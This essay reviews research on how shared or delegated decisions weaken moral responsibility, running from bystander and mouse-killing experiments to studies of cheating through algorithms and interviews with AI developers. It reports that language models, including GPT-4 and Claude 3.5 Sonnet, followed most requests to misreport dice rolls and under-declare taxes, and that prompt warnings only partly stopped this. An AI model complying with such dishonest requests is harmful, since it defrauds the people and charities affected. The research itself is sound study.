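Bystanders usually do help in street conflicts. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa for *Would I be Helped?*. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). Somebody was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene* adds that the cameras covered nightlife districts, where drink may have made people bolder, and that the design cannot establish what caused anyone to intervene.

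The two studies address different questions, and their findings are compatible. Each person in a crowd may be less likely to act than if alone, but the crowd may still contain enough people who act. The settings also differ in a way that matters for software teams. People in a street can see the fight and one another, and they notice at once if nobody has acted. Darley and Latané's students heard the emergency over an intercom but could not see or talk to the other listeners. The people behind the refund agent work for separate companies, and most of them know even less than the students did, because they have never heard of the fault. A team that discusses a known fault in a shared channel, where everyone can see whether anybody has taken it on, is more like the people in the street.

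### When one person is enough to cause harm

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, reversed the bystanders' situation, so that one person could cause the harm and only the whole group could prevent it. They offered 124 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy mouse. Anyone who took the money knew that the mouse would be gassed and had watched a video showing how. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person who chose the money received €10 whatever the others did, but if even one person chose it, all eight mice were killed. Nobody knew what the others had chosen.

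Pivotality is the chance that one person's choice changes the outcome. In such a group, my refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. If each of them takes the money with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that all seven refuse is (1 − *p*)⁷. This is 48% for *p* = 0.1 and 8% for *p* = 0.3, so a fairly small drop in my trust in the others removes most of the influence I expect to have.

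Suppose a woman in the group would want at least €100 to have the eight mice killed. Deciding alone, she turns down €10. In the group, she multiplies the €100 by her chance of making a difference. If she expects one in ten of the others to take the money, refusing is worth about €48 to her, so she refuses. If she expects three in ten to take it, refusing is worth about €8, so she takes the €10. Her values are the same in both cases. Once she takes the money, everyone else in the group is a little less likely to make a difference by refusing, so people with stronger scruples also have reason to take it. Falk and colleagues call this "moral unraveling".

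Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. All the mice in the groups died, but this was almost entirely because of the voting rule, under which one member taking the money was enough to kill a group's mice. If people in groups had behaved exactly like people on their own, the chance that all eight members of a group would refuse would have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1%. A company in which any one of eight people can release a harmful feature has the same problem, even if working together makes none of them less scrupulous.

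Participants' expectations do support the psychological effect. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) reported that 17 people in the groups expected nobody else to take the money, and only one of the 17 took it. People who wanted the €10 might have convinced themselves that they had no influence. To check this, Falk and Szech asked uninvolved observers to estimate the chance of being pivotal in a similar experiment, and the observers' estimates were about the same as the participants'.

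That similar experiment replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. The share of people who chose the money rose from 39.7% alone to 58.3% in groups, a larger effect with stronger statistical support than in the mouse experiment. When the groups learned the result and chose again, their share rose by another 12.5 points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed. Participants had greatly overestimated their influence in the first round, and learning how little they had made them behave worse. This gives some reason to doubt that the most experienced people in a large organisation will be the ones who act on conscience.

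In the mouse groups, a low opinion of the others was an excuse for taking the money. Whether a builder can use the same excuse depends on which arrangement she is in. In the refund case, any one of four people, including the plugin author, could prevent most of the errors. Suppose the plugin author thinks each of the other three has only a 10% chance of fixing the fault. The chance that none of them will is 0.9³, or 73%, so her low opinion of them is a reason to act, because her own fix will probably be needed.

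### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Economists use the term "replacement logic" for the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing anyway. Andrew Fastow, the CFO who went to prison for helping to hide the energy company Enron's losses, said that if he had objected, his employers would have found another CFO. He added that being replaceable did not excuse him, any more than it would excuse a murderer.

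Falk and colleagues had 30 groups make the charity decision one person at a time, with each person knowing what the earlier ones had chosen. About 32% of people took the money when doing so would destroy the donation, compared with about 95% once somebody had already destroyed it. In the first round, 43.3% of those who chose first took the money, which made them no more selfish than people deciding alone. By the second round, when most had seen that their restraint achieved nothing, 76.7% of first movers took the money.

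People have a similar excuse in markets, since another buyer is usually available. In an earlier mouse experiment, Falk and Szech found that people were substantially more willing to have a mouse killed when trading with others than when choosing alone (abstract reprinted in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market*, 2013). Trading also involves bargaining and watching other people trade, so the availability of other buyers may not fully explain the difference.

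The later people in the charity experiment were right that they could no longer save the donation, but an engineer who says that a colleague would have written the same code is guessing. Her refusal might delay the launch or prompt someone to ask why. It might also hand the work to a less careful colleague, which would be a good reason to stay. The experiments don't show which would happen, though they suggest she will find it easier to write the code if she believes she is replaceable.

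In the mouse groups, about 18% of those who saw no chance of making a difference still turned down the money, and the figure for the charity groups was almost identical. Falk and colleagues interpret these refusals as following a moral rule regardless of consequences. A professional rule against shipping an agent with a known fault might work the same way for people who took it seriously, because they would not have to estimate their own influence first.

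### Delegation and blame

A manager can also benefit from a harmful decision while having someone else make it. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), the economists Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had participants either divide a sum of money with a stranger themselves or hire another participant to divide it for them. The strangers received significantly less when a hired agent made the division, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants could get more money without taking the stranger's share themselves, by repeatedly choosing agents who brought back more, and the agents had an incentive to do so because they wanted to be hired again.

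Nobody in that experiment gave a cruel order, so it is a plausible model of procurement. The marketplace could invite bids for a refund system and choose the supplier with the lowest refund costs without ever asking anyone to refuse honest customers.

Delegation also protects people from punishment. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher put participants in groups of four. One player could split 20 points equally, or take nine, give nine to a second player, and leave one each for the other two. The first player could also delegate this choice to the second. The losers mostly punished whoever chose the unfair split, even when that was the delegate and the first player had profited equally. People delegated more often when they knew that punishment was possible.

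Elish's moral crumple zone describes where blame falls after accidents, and this experiment shows how people can shift it there on purpose. But Bartling and Fischbacher's delegate could have chosen the equal split and so deserved some of the blame, whereas the overseer who reviews 400 refund decisions a month has no choice about the other 199,600. The delegate in both experiments was also a person, and a person can object or take the blame in a way that software cannot.

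### Sense of agency under orders

Sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action and its effects. People who say "I was only following orders" may be making an excuse or describing how the action felt. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues tried to find out which. Pairs of volunteers took turns giving each other mildly painful shocks, or taking each other's money, for a small profit. Sometimes they chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter told them which key to press. Each key press set off a tone a fraction of a second later, and the volunteers estimated the delay.

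People tend to perceive a voluntary act and its effect as closer together in time than they are. The volunteers judged the delays to be longer under orders than when they chose freely, which Caspar and colleagues took as a sign that the volunteers felt less like the cause when following orders. Their brains also responded less strongly to the tone under orders. An excuse invented afterwards would not obviously affect either measurement. Psychologists dispute, however, whether the time judgement measures a sense of agency or only a belief that one event caused another, and a weaker feeling of agency does not make anyone less responsible.

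In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues also tested people who ordered a shock without pressing the key, and people who only passed the order on. When the victim received a shock, brain regions associated with empathy were less active in both groups than in people who gave the shock themselves. A chain of command might therefore contain nobody who feels fully responsible, because the person who chose the act is not the person who carried it out.

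An engineer is seldom as constrained as a volunteer whom an experimenter tells to press a particular key, because her manager gives her a goal and she makes hundreds of choices about how to reach it. The volunteer's act also takes effect in less than a second, so researchers can learn little from it about code that starts refusing customers three months after the engineer wrote it.

### Salaried work and statistical harm

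Nearly everyone in these experiments knew or believed that their choice would hurt somebody. Milgram's teachers heard the protests in most versions, and the people in Bonn had seen the video. By contrast, the plugin author who returns an empty field doesn't know that she is refusing anyone a refund. The experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to what builders might do after they learn of a harm, but a poor one to how they come to cause it. Lack of information is enough to explain how they cause it, without assuming that they care any less about the people affected.

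The victims of an agent's mistakes are also anonymous, and a few experiments have examined the effect of anonymity separately. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) asked people whether a military pilot should bomb a dangerous target if the bomb would also kill a bystander. Few said yes when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was. Some participants may have assumed that a person near an enemy target was probably an enemy too. A refund team could reason similarly about customers it has never met, some of whom are trying to cheat the shop.

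Even partial anonymity seems to affect how people treat each other when the stakes are real. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) found that people consistently treated others more selfishly when those others appeared blurred on screen. A complaints dashboard without names or faces removes far more identifying detail than blurring does.

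Some evidence suggests that people do not always treat distance as an excuse. Nagel and Waldmann, in *On having very long arms*, found that people judge someone to have a stronger duty to help when that person's means of helping are close to the victims, even if the person is far away. By this standard, an engineer who can send a correction to every shop by the evening counts as close to the people affected. But participants were judging other people's duties, and Milgram's results give us reason not to assume that people behave as they think others should.

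When harm is statistical, whether a builder's choice is pivotal depends on whom she counts. The plugin author's correction will almost certainly make no difference to the marketplace's next customer, but it will almost certainly help most of the 1,000 people the agent would otherwise wrongly refuse this month. She will never be able to name any of them. Participants in the mouse experiment could not have seen their choice this way, because each group's decision was about eight particular mice.

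The effect sizes are even harder to transfer. An experiment lasts an hour, and its participants are strangers who earn a few euros. An engineer has months to think again, ask colleagues and read complaints, but that is also long enough to get used to the complaints. Her salary is a much stronger reason to keep quiet than €10, though her professional reputation may also be a stronger reason to speak up. None of these studies shows which reason is stronger.

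These experiments also reveal little about people who care but lack power, because Milgram's teachers could stop and the students in Rutchick's laboratory could put the remaining ladybirds aside. The exception is the charity sequence, in which some people could no longer save the donation and almost all of them took the money. Someone who saw only their choices would have concluded that almost none of the participants in Bonn cared about children with cancer. An engineer whose warnings have never changed a release may likewise stop writing them because they make no difference, and her managers could easily mistake that for indifference.

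## Experiments on handing a decision to a machine

In the experiments on delegation between people, a hired agent could refuse an unfair instruction, and whoever gave it had to ask another person to carry it out. Software partly removes both obstacles. It may carry out a request that a person would refuse, and people can instruct it in ways that would be odd with a colleague, such as choosing its training data or turning a dial towards profit.

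### Cheating at dice through an algorithm

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether the way people instruct a machine affects how much they cheat. They used the die-roll task, a standard measure of dishonesty, in which a participant watches ten die rolls on a screen and reports each result, earning one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are small, but in earlier research, people who cheated at this task were also more likely to dodge fares and mislead customers.

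The first study had 597 participants, chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to let a simple algorithm report for them. In the second study, with 801 participants, people in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and its figures for the machine groups cover only those people. The two studies produced very similar results.

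| Who reports | What the participant does | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Types in each result | About 95% |
| A machine with explicit rules | States what the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine with training data | Picks one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Sets a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

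Köbis and colleagues explain this through the moral cost of cheating, meaning the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has plainly written a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the machine to work out the lie. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research, compares this to asking someone to minimise your tax bill and then looking the other way.

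Honesty was just as low in the first study, where participants had no choice about delegating, so the results can't be due to people who are inclined to cheat being keener to delegate. Köbis and colleagues had wrongly expected more people to delegate when the interface was vaguer. People seem to have used the cover of a vague interface when they had it, but they didn't delegate more often to get it.

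The dial makes dishonesty look somewhat more common than it was, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. If everyone had set it at random, about 14% would have been honest, which is very close to the actual result. But participants did not choose at random, since between a third and a half of the dishonest ones turned the dial all the way to profit, compared with the one in six expected by chance. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

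The result for explicit rules is harder to explain. Participants who wrote rules could not be vague about what they wanted the machine to do, yet honesty still fell from 95% to 75%, which Köbis and colleagues had not predicted. Delegation may have some effect of its own, or it may be easier to write one dishonest rule in advance than to lie after each roll.

Köbis and colleagues also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers. The experiments therefore show that the interface changed what people did, but the explanation that it weakened their sense of responsibility is still an inference.

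### Written instructions for people and chatbots

People usually instruct current AI agents in ordinary language, much as they would instruct a colleague. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot, and also reported rolls themselves. They said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human agent, so writing to a machine instead of a person did not obviously add to whatever distance the dial created.

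The large difference was in how the agents responded to instructions to cheat. Another 975 people acted as agents and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Both the human agents and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, followed nearly all the honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. To check whether people had simply worded their requests differently, the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, and the gap remained.

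If 100 people each ask for the maximum amount of cheating, human agents will deliver it to 42 of them and GPT-4 to 93. Switching from human agents to GPT-4 more than doubles the cheating, although nobody has become less scrupulous. The same could happen at the invented marketplace. If its managers told the refund staff to turn down valid claims, some of the staff would probably pay the customers anyway. Replacing the staff with an agent would remove that protection without anyone having decided to remove it.

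The fourth study repeated the test in a setting where cheating had a victim. In it, 695 people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a "tax". On average, they wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0%. This difference is statistically reliable but small, and outside raters could not detect it in the written instructions. Human agents obeyed 26% of the requests to declare nothing, while GPT-4 obeyed 61%. Both figures are lower than in the dice game, perhaps because people recognise tax evasion as wrong, including those who wrote the model's training text.

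In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls, instead of giving it instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Companies buy software in a similar way, since a buyer can compare two refund agents by how much money each saved its previous customers without asking how.

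### Warnings added to the prompt

Köbis and colleagues then tried to stop the models from cheating by adding a warning to the prompt. The warning was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions and is normally hidden from users, or at the end of the user's message.

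Without a warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for maximum cheating in the dice game, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, usually reported honestly after any of the warnings. The other three usually kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message. Putting the ban there also worked best in the tax game. The task-specific reminder had no measurable effect in that game when it was in the system prompt.

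Nobody who wants to cheat will add such a ban to their own request, but a deployer's software could add it automatically. The deployer would still have to foresee each kind of dishonesty and write a ban for it, which is harder. A rule against misreporting dice is easy to write because there is only one way to cheat, but a refund agent could mislead a customer about the deadline, the evidence required, the right to appeal, or other things.

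The developers of all four models have since replaced them, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests on models from 2026. The nearest equivalent is a set of simulations that Anthropic (2026) ran in the summer on models from six companies. The researchers were looking for failures, including "harmful compliance", in which a model follows a user's harmful request, and did not design the simulations to measure how often an ordinary dishonest request would succeed. The 93% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a current agent would do. The results for the dial and the training data are less dated, because the machine in those studies was a simple algorithm and the researchers were measuring what people asked it to do.

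### A machine as messenger or partner

People may also use a machine to feel better about a selfish choice they make themselves. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the stranger a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so anyway, and they gave the stranger significantly less.

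Tontrup and Sprigman replaced ChatGPT with a plain computer program that followed the same procedure. They wanted to separate the effect of a machine that seems capable of bearing responsibility from the effect of putting any software between two people. Participants who thought the AI was more responsible for the transfer were more likely to involve it.

Since participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. People with a stronger concern for others, who would normally give more, were more likely than selfish people to involve ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman interpret this as a sign that these people had more guilt to avoid. If that is right, a company can't protect its customers just by hiring conscientious people, because they may be the ones who find a machine's involvement most useful. Participants' beliefs about responsibility are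 weaker evidence, because someone who has already decided to keep most of the money has a motive to believe that ChatGPT shares the blame.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, found much less difference between sharing a decision with a machine and sharing it with a person. Their 399 participants, mostly students in Jena, Germany, played a game in which decision-makers chose whether to split money equally with a recipient or take more for themselves. Some decided alone, some with another person and some with a computer. In the shared versions, an equal split gave everyone €10, while an unequal one gave the two decision-makers €12 each and the recipient €2. The unequal split took effect only if both partners chose it, so either could protect the recipient, whereas in the Bonn mouse groups one selfish choice was enough to cause the harm.

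Sharing a decision with a computer seems to make people feel less responsible, about as much as sharing it with a person does. Kirchkamp and Strobel expected people to feel more responsible when their partner was a computer, since a computer can't carry guilt. In their experiment, the computer chose the unequal split as often as people had in earlier sessions, and the participants knew this. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who shared the decision with another person felt about 14 points less responsible for the outcome than people who decided alone. With a computer as partner, they felt about 16 points less responsible, and the difference between the two partners was not significant.

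The participants' behaviour changed less than their feelings. Selfish choices were least common among people who decided alone and most common among those with a human partner, but neither these differences nor the differences in guilt were significant. Each version had only about 60 active decision-makers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its computer was also unusually predictable, so participants could not easily claim that they had no idea what it would do.

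### When programming a machine made people more cooperative

Some experiments have found that people behave better when they act through a machine. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) used a social dilemma, where each person gains by being selfish but everyone does worse if all of them are. Participants either made a driver's choices themselves or programmed a self-driving car to make them, and they cooperated more when programming the car. De Melo and his colleagues concluded that programming made the short-term rewards of selfishness less noticeable.

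*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) describes research with 1,225 volunteers. In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch says the team had expected programming a machine to make people more selfish, because earlier work suggested that acting through a human representative does.

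*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion using a game about avoiding a shared loss. Each of six players starts with 40 units of money and pays zero, two or four units into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120 units, everyone keeps their remaining money. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it. The group succeeds if its members pay an average of two units per round, but each would prefer the others to pay.

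When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. In a second version, each player picked one of five ready-made agents to play all ten rounds, and 13 of 15 groups succeeded. In a third, each player set up an agent by choosing its opening payment and how it would react to the others' payments, and 7 of 8 groups succeeded.

These samples are too small to settle much. Taken together, the groups with agents succeeded 20 times out of 23. If agents made no difference, a gap at least this large between those groups and the human groups would appear by chance about one time in five (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The human groups also came from an earlier experiment by the same team, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to play with or without an agent. When groups mixed three people with three agents, 11 of 16 succeeded, hardly better than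 people on their own.

It is also debatable how moral this cooperation was. Players who paid in were protecting their own remaining money as well as everyone else's, and no outsider stood to lose anything. An agent can help in such a game by sticking to a plan when its owner would have panicked or retaliated, but this does not show that the owner cared more about other people.

### Testing the planning explanation

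These findings may differ because explicit planning makes people fairer, while vague goals give them an excuse to be unfair. The people who programmed cars had to decide in advance how the cars should behave, whereas the people with the dial could leave the details to the machine.

The best evidence for the first half of this explanation comes from another of de Melo's experiments, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe. Participants treated others more fairly when they acted through a machine, but they were just as fair when they stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation, without any talk of programming. Planning ahead, rather than using a machine, seems to have made them fairer.

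But explicit planning doesn't make people fairer in general. In the dice game, people who wrote a full set of rules, which is also an explicit plan for every situation, were less honest than people who reported roll by roll. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite several studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are when they bargain directly.

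The simpler account that planning ahead helps people pursue whatever goal they already have fits most of these results better. In the collective-risk game, players do better by cooperating, so a planner cooperates. In a negotiation, a planner bargains harder, and in the dice game the only thing to plan is how much to take. De Melo's fairness result fits this account less well, unless, as de Melo suspected, those participants thought mainly about what people would consider fair. Researchers could test the account by asking people to write out their dice reports in advance with no machine involved. If honesty still fell to 75%, the drop would have little to do with the machine.

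*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether vague goals give people an excuse to cheat. The three interfaces in the dice game differed in many ways besides vagueness, so this study kept the dial and changed one thing at a time. Half of the 788 participants could preview exactly what the algorithm would report at each setting. Separately, half saw the usual labels, "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and the other half saw "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

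The preview made no significant difference to cheating, although participants who had it tried more settings and predicted their earnings more accurately. The average setting was 4.28 out of 7 with the preview and 4.09 without it. The moral labels had a large effect, lowering the average from 4.80 to 3.56. The most common choice was the most dishonest setting under the usual labels (31% of participants) and complete honesty under the moral labels (30%).

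If people had been using uncertainty about what the machine would do as an excuse, the preview should have removed it. The word "profit" seems to have given them an excuse instead, a clear case of what Bandura called euphemistic labelling. A more innocent interpretation is that, in a paid online experiment, participants assume they have permission to use a control marked "maximize profit". Engelmann and colleagues' participants did rate high settings as more acceptable under the neutral labels, so some of the 85% who were dishonest with the original dial may not have thought they were cheating.

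Words can't be the whole explanation, though. Even with "cheating" printed on the dial, 20% of people chose the maximum and only 30% were fully honest, whereas about 75% of those who wrote explicit rules for Köbis and colleagues were fully honest. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough. A dial may tempt people partly because it offers a compromise. About a fifth of Engelmann and colleagues' participants chose the exact midpoint, and a person who would never write down a lie might still find the middle of a scale reasonable.

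### Private gain and products for strangers

These participants were all deciding for themselves, and most stood to gain directly from the result. The dice players kept the extra cents, and the people who involved ChatGPT kept what they didn't give away. An engineer who builds a refund agent, by contrast, gets nothing when it refuses a particular customer. She might earn a bonus if the product sells well, but that depends on thousands of decisions and many other people's work.

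The dice players had more in common with a deployer or an operator. An executive who tells a team to "minimise refund costs" has given much the same instruction as someone who turns the dial to profit, and the savings go to the business. If the experiments apply to anyone in the chain, they probably apply to deployers and operators. But the executive has to explain the results to colleagues and perhaps to regulators, whereas the dice players were anonymous and risked nothing.

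A builder's position is different because she designs the interface. She decides whether a shop must write out its refund rules or can simply move a slider towards "savings", and she may never learn what the shops chose. A model developer similarly influences whether an agent will carry out a dishonest request from any business that uses the model. The experiments suggest that these choices affect how much dishonesty occurs. They don't show whether builders and developers feel responsible for it, because the researchers designed the interface in every experiment.

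Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, used a set-up closer to a builder's work. Their participants' choices became training data for an algorithm, and the researchers varied how much each person's data influenced it. Someone who labels examples for a commercial model is in a similar position, contributing a small share of the material behind decisions she will never see.

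As in the experiments between people, the participants knew what they were doing and were free to act differently. By contrast, an engineer who chooses a default for missing courier records can favour the shop without thinking of it as a lie. An operator who inherits an agent already set to cut costs may not have permission to change that setting.

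## Interviews with people who build AI systems

Researchers have mostly used interviews to find out whether people who build AI for a living know about the harm they may cause, and whether they are as free to act differently as the participants in the dice experiments. Interviews show what builders think their job includes and whom they expect to deal with the rest. They can't establish that distance causes neglect, because nobody randomly assigns engineers to work near or far from customers.

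### Who set the limits, before agents were common

For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from universities, government and private companies. Their projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. All of them regarded ethics as a critical part of their work, and they knew about prominent failures such as Robodebt. But they named many others besides themselves as responsible for a system's ethics. In their accounts, lawmakers, employers and clients set the limits before the work began, and once it was finished, responsibility passed to users and to the machine itself as it kept learning.

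One public-sector practitioner said that an organisation's first question about using data was whether it was legal, while ethics was "so nebulous that it's nice to think about". Another practitioner trusted the company's motto to keep the work ethical but could not remember everything it stood for. A third said the final decision was up to the client.

Executives often passed on a goal and nothing else. One practitioner said that managers ask data scientists for more profit or more clicks, without any moral guidance, and that the data scientists then maximise it. These data scientists are in much the same position as the algorithm behind the profit dial in the dice experiment, except that they can object.

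Practitioners did assign some responsibility to themselves. Clients told them "what to do, not how to do it", as one academic put it, and rarely understood the technical work well enough to check it. Another academic chose a quick improvement over a better one because they had only an afternoon to spare. A third practitioner worried that people in the field settle trade-offs naively, from their own experience, without understanding what those trade-offs mean for others. Orr and Davis call these practitioners "constrained autonomous agents". Lack of power does not explain these technical choices well, since nobody else was in a position to make them.

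### How modular software moves harm elsewhere

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) traces this habit of looking elsewhere to the way engineers write software. It draws on interviews with 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Engineers usually divide a large program into modules that hide their inner workings, so people working on one module need to know only what goes into and comes out of the others. Hundreds of people can then work on a program that none of them fully understands. In the refund case, the framework author has to know that the courier plugin returns a field, but not what an empty field will mean for a customer.

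The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed readily agreed that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that somebody elsewhere in the AI supply chain should deal with it.

An academic at the top of the chain had developed a general procedure for improving machine-learning models. He was pleased that its possible uses were nearly endless. When the interviewer asked whether any of them concerned him, he mentioned only the general ways people can abuse machine learning. Engineers near the top were especially likely to call technology neutral. One compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to make gun barrels.

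One engineer in Widder and Nafus's study, who worked in the middle of the supply chain, had built a machine-translation demonstration from open-source parts, mainly to show off its speed and accuracy. He did not take full responsibility for the framework, because it was an open-source project he had not built. He didn't check the translations for bias either, because he considered the demonstration unfinished and expected the next engineer to know about bias. He thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. He could have chosen a different framework or measured the bias himself, but Widder and Nafus did not think he was making excuses. He had begun the interview by apologising that such a simple project would be of little use to research on ethics.

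Near the bottom, a technical lead built virtual-reality software for clients in the defence industry. His company vetted its customers, and he worried about flaws in the code and about depending on headsets from Facebook, which he did not trust. Although working on a finished product had brought him nearer to its users, he was glad to have programme managers as a "buffer" between them and the engineers, and he wanted to take part in fewer customer conversations.

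The engineers believed that their control over harm grew as a product came closer to one particular use, which is only partly true. The person closest to that use, such as the operator in the refund case, knows more about who might be hurt, but the person furthest from it, such as the model developer, can make a change that reaches everyone.

The academic fits Bauman's account, in which the people furthest from the victims feel least responsible, and the translation engineer fits Bandura's account of intermediaries. But one or two interviewees at each level are far too few to support one theory over the other.

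Moral distance increases as a product gains clients. One participant, who studied how people used an open-source framework, knew all its current clients but expected that he no longer would once it had 10,000. Other participants had no time set aside for ethics, and some teams gave the ethics paperwork to contractors, who had little say over the product.

### What still connected engineers to users

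Reputation was one connection. One company had cancelled a contract after the press reported that the client was using the company's software unethically. An engineer there explained that public opinion of a company's morals affects its profits. Other engineers worried about their own reputations. Concern for its reputation can lead a company to act even if it doesn't care about the victims, but only if the harm attracts attention. If a thousand customers who don't know one another each lose a small refund, the press probably won't report it.

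Empathy sometimes influenced developers even without publicity. Members of a team building a body scanner tried it on themselves and told each other how it felt to see the results. The engineer who described this attributed the empathy to his colleagues rather than to the company's official enthusiasm for its customers. Friends could have a similar influence. An engineer who worked on a general-purpose framework found it hard to answer when friends asked whether his work helped drones kill, because he couldn't honestly say that AI was not used for that.

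The clearest case involved a computer-vision engineer whose client wanted what it called "object tracking". In the client's videos, she saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night. The system would have reported them as idle whenever they took a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away, and she was thankful that it did.

She may have been the only person on the project who had looked at the videos. Her case loosely resembles Milgram's experiments, in which teachers obeyed less often when the learner was in the same room. But looking at the videos may not explain her resistance, because someone who examines the training data closely may have been more conscientious to begin with. Her story also suggests that engineers are not powerless. She and her colleagues ended the project by delaying it, although they did not refuse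 openly, which suggests they thought open refusal was unsafe or useless.

Another engineer's team had removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detection program into one that identifies people. He knew that others could build the missing parts, which is the same fact people rely on when they excuse their work by saying someone else would do it anyway. Even so, removing the parts had made misuse slower and harder.

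### What developers of AI agents worry about

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about agents, from interviews with 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. The developers' agents answered customers' questions, repaired computer systems and handled bank transactions, among other things. All 35 had already worked on reducing the risks of their products.

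Before the interview, each developer was given eight principles, such as privacy, fairness and accountability, and picked the three that were most concerning for their product. They then rated how relevant the risks listed under those three were. During the interview, they ranked five randomly drawn risks from those they had rated relevant, and explained their ranking. They then mapped the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce, along with the safeguards against each.

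The table lists the concerns that developers raised most often about their agents. The safeguards correspond only roughly to these concerns because Lee and colleagues grouped safeguards by how they worked.

| Concern | Developers who raised it | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate results, which get worse over many steps | 19 of 35 | A second model that checks the first; easier tasks; retries |
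| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 of 35 | Visible records of each step; links to sources |
| Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 of 35 | Filters; dummy data; the same access limits for the agent as for its user |
| Attacks on, or damage to, the tools and data the agent uses | 10 of 35 | Fewer and more narrowly defined tools; actions that people can undo |
| An agent breaking the rules in its instructions | 8 of 35 | A person's approval before risky actions such as deletion |
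| Different behaviour in similar cases | 8 of 35 | Fixed workflows; restricted answers |
| Uncertainty over who is responsible for an action | 8 of 35 | Records of each step, which help to find the fault but do not assign responsibility |

When developers explained their rankings, they mostly talked about the product. They gave priority to risks that would make the agent do its job badly, fail after launch, put users off or break a regulation. They also considered what their clients and managers wanted. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put these concerns ahead of wider harms such as job losses and threats to users' privacy.

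Some developers listed harm to outsiders among their risks, but rarely at the top. Of the 35 developers, 24 chose performance and testing as one of their three principles, two chose fairness, and three chose human, social and environmental wellbeing. Both developers who chose fairness included discrimination by the agent in their five risks, and both seem to have ranked it last, if the published lists run from most to least important. The only developer who put an effect on people's lives first worked on healthcare and listed the danger that agents would reduce people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

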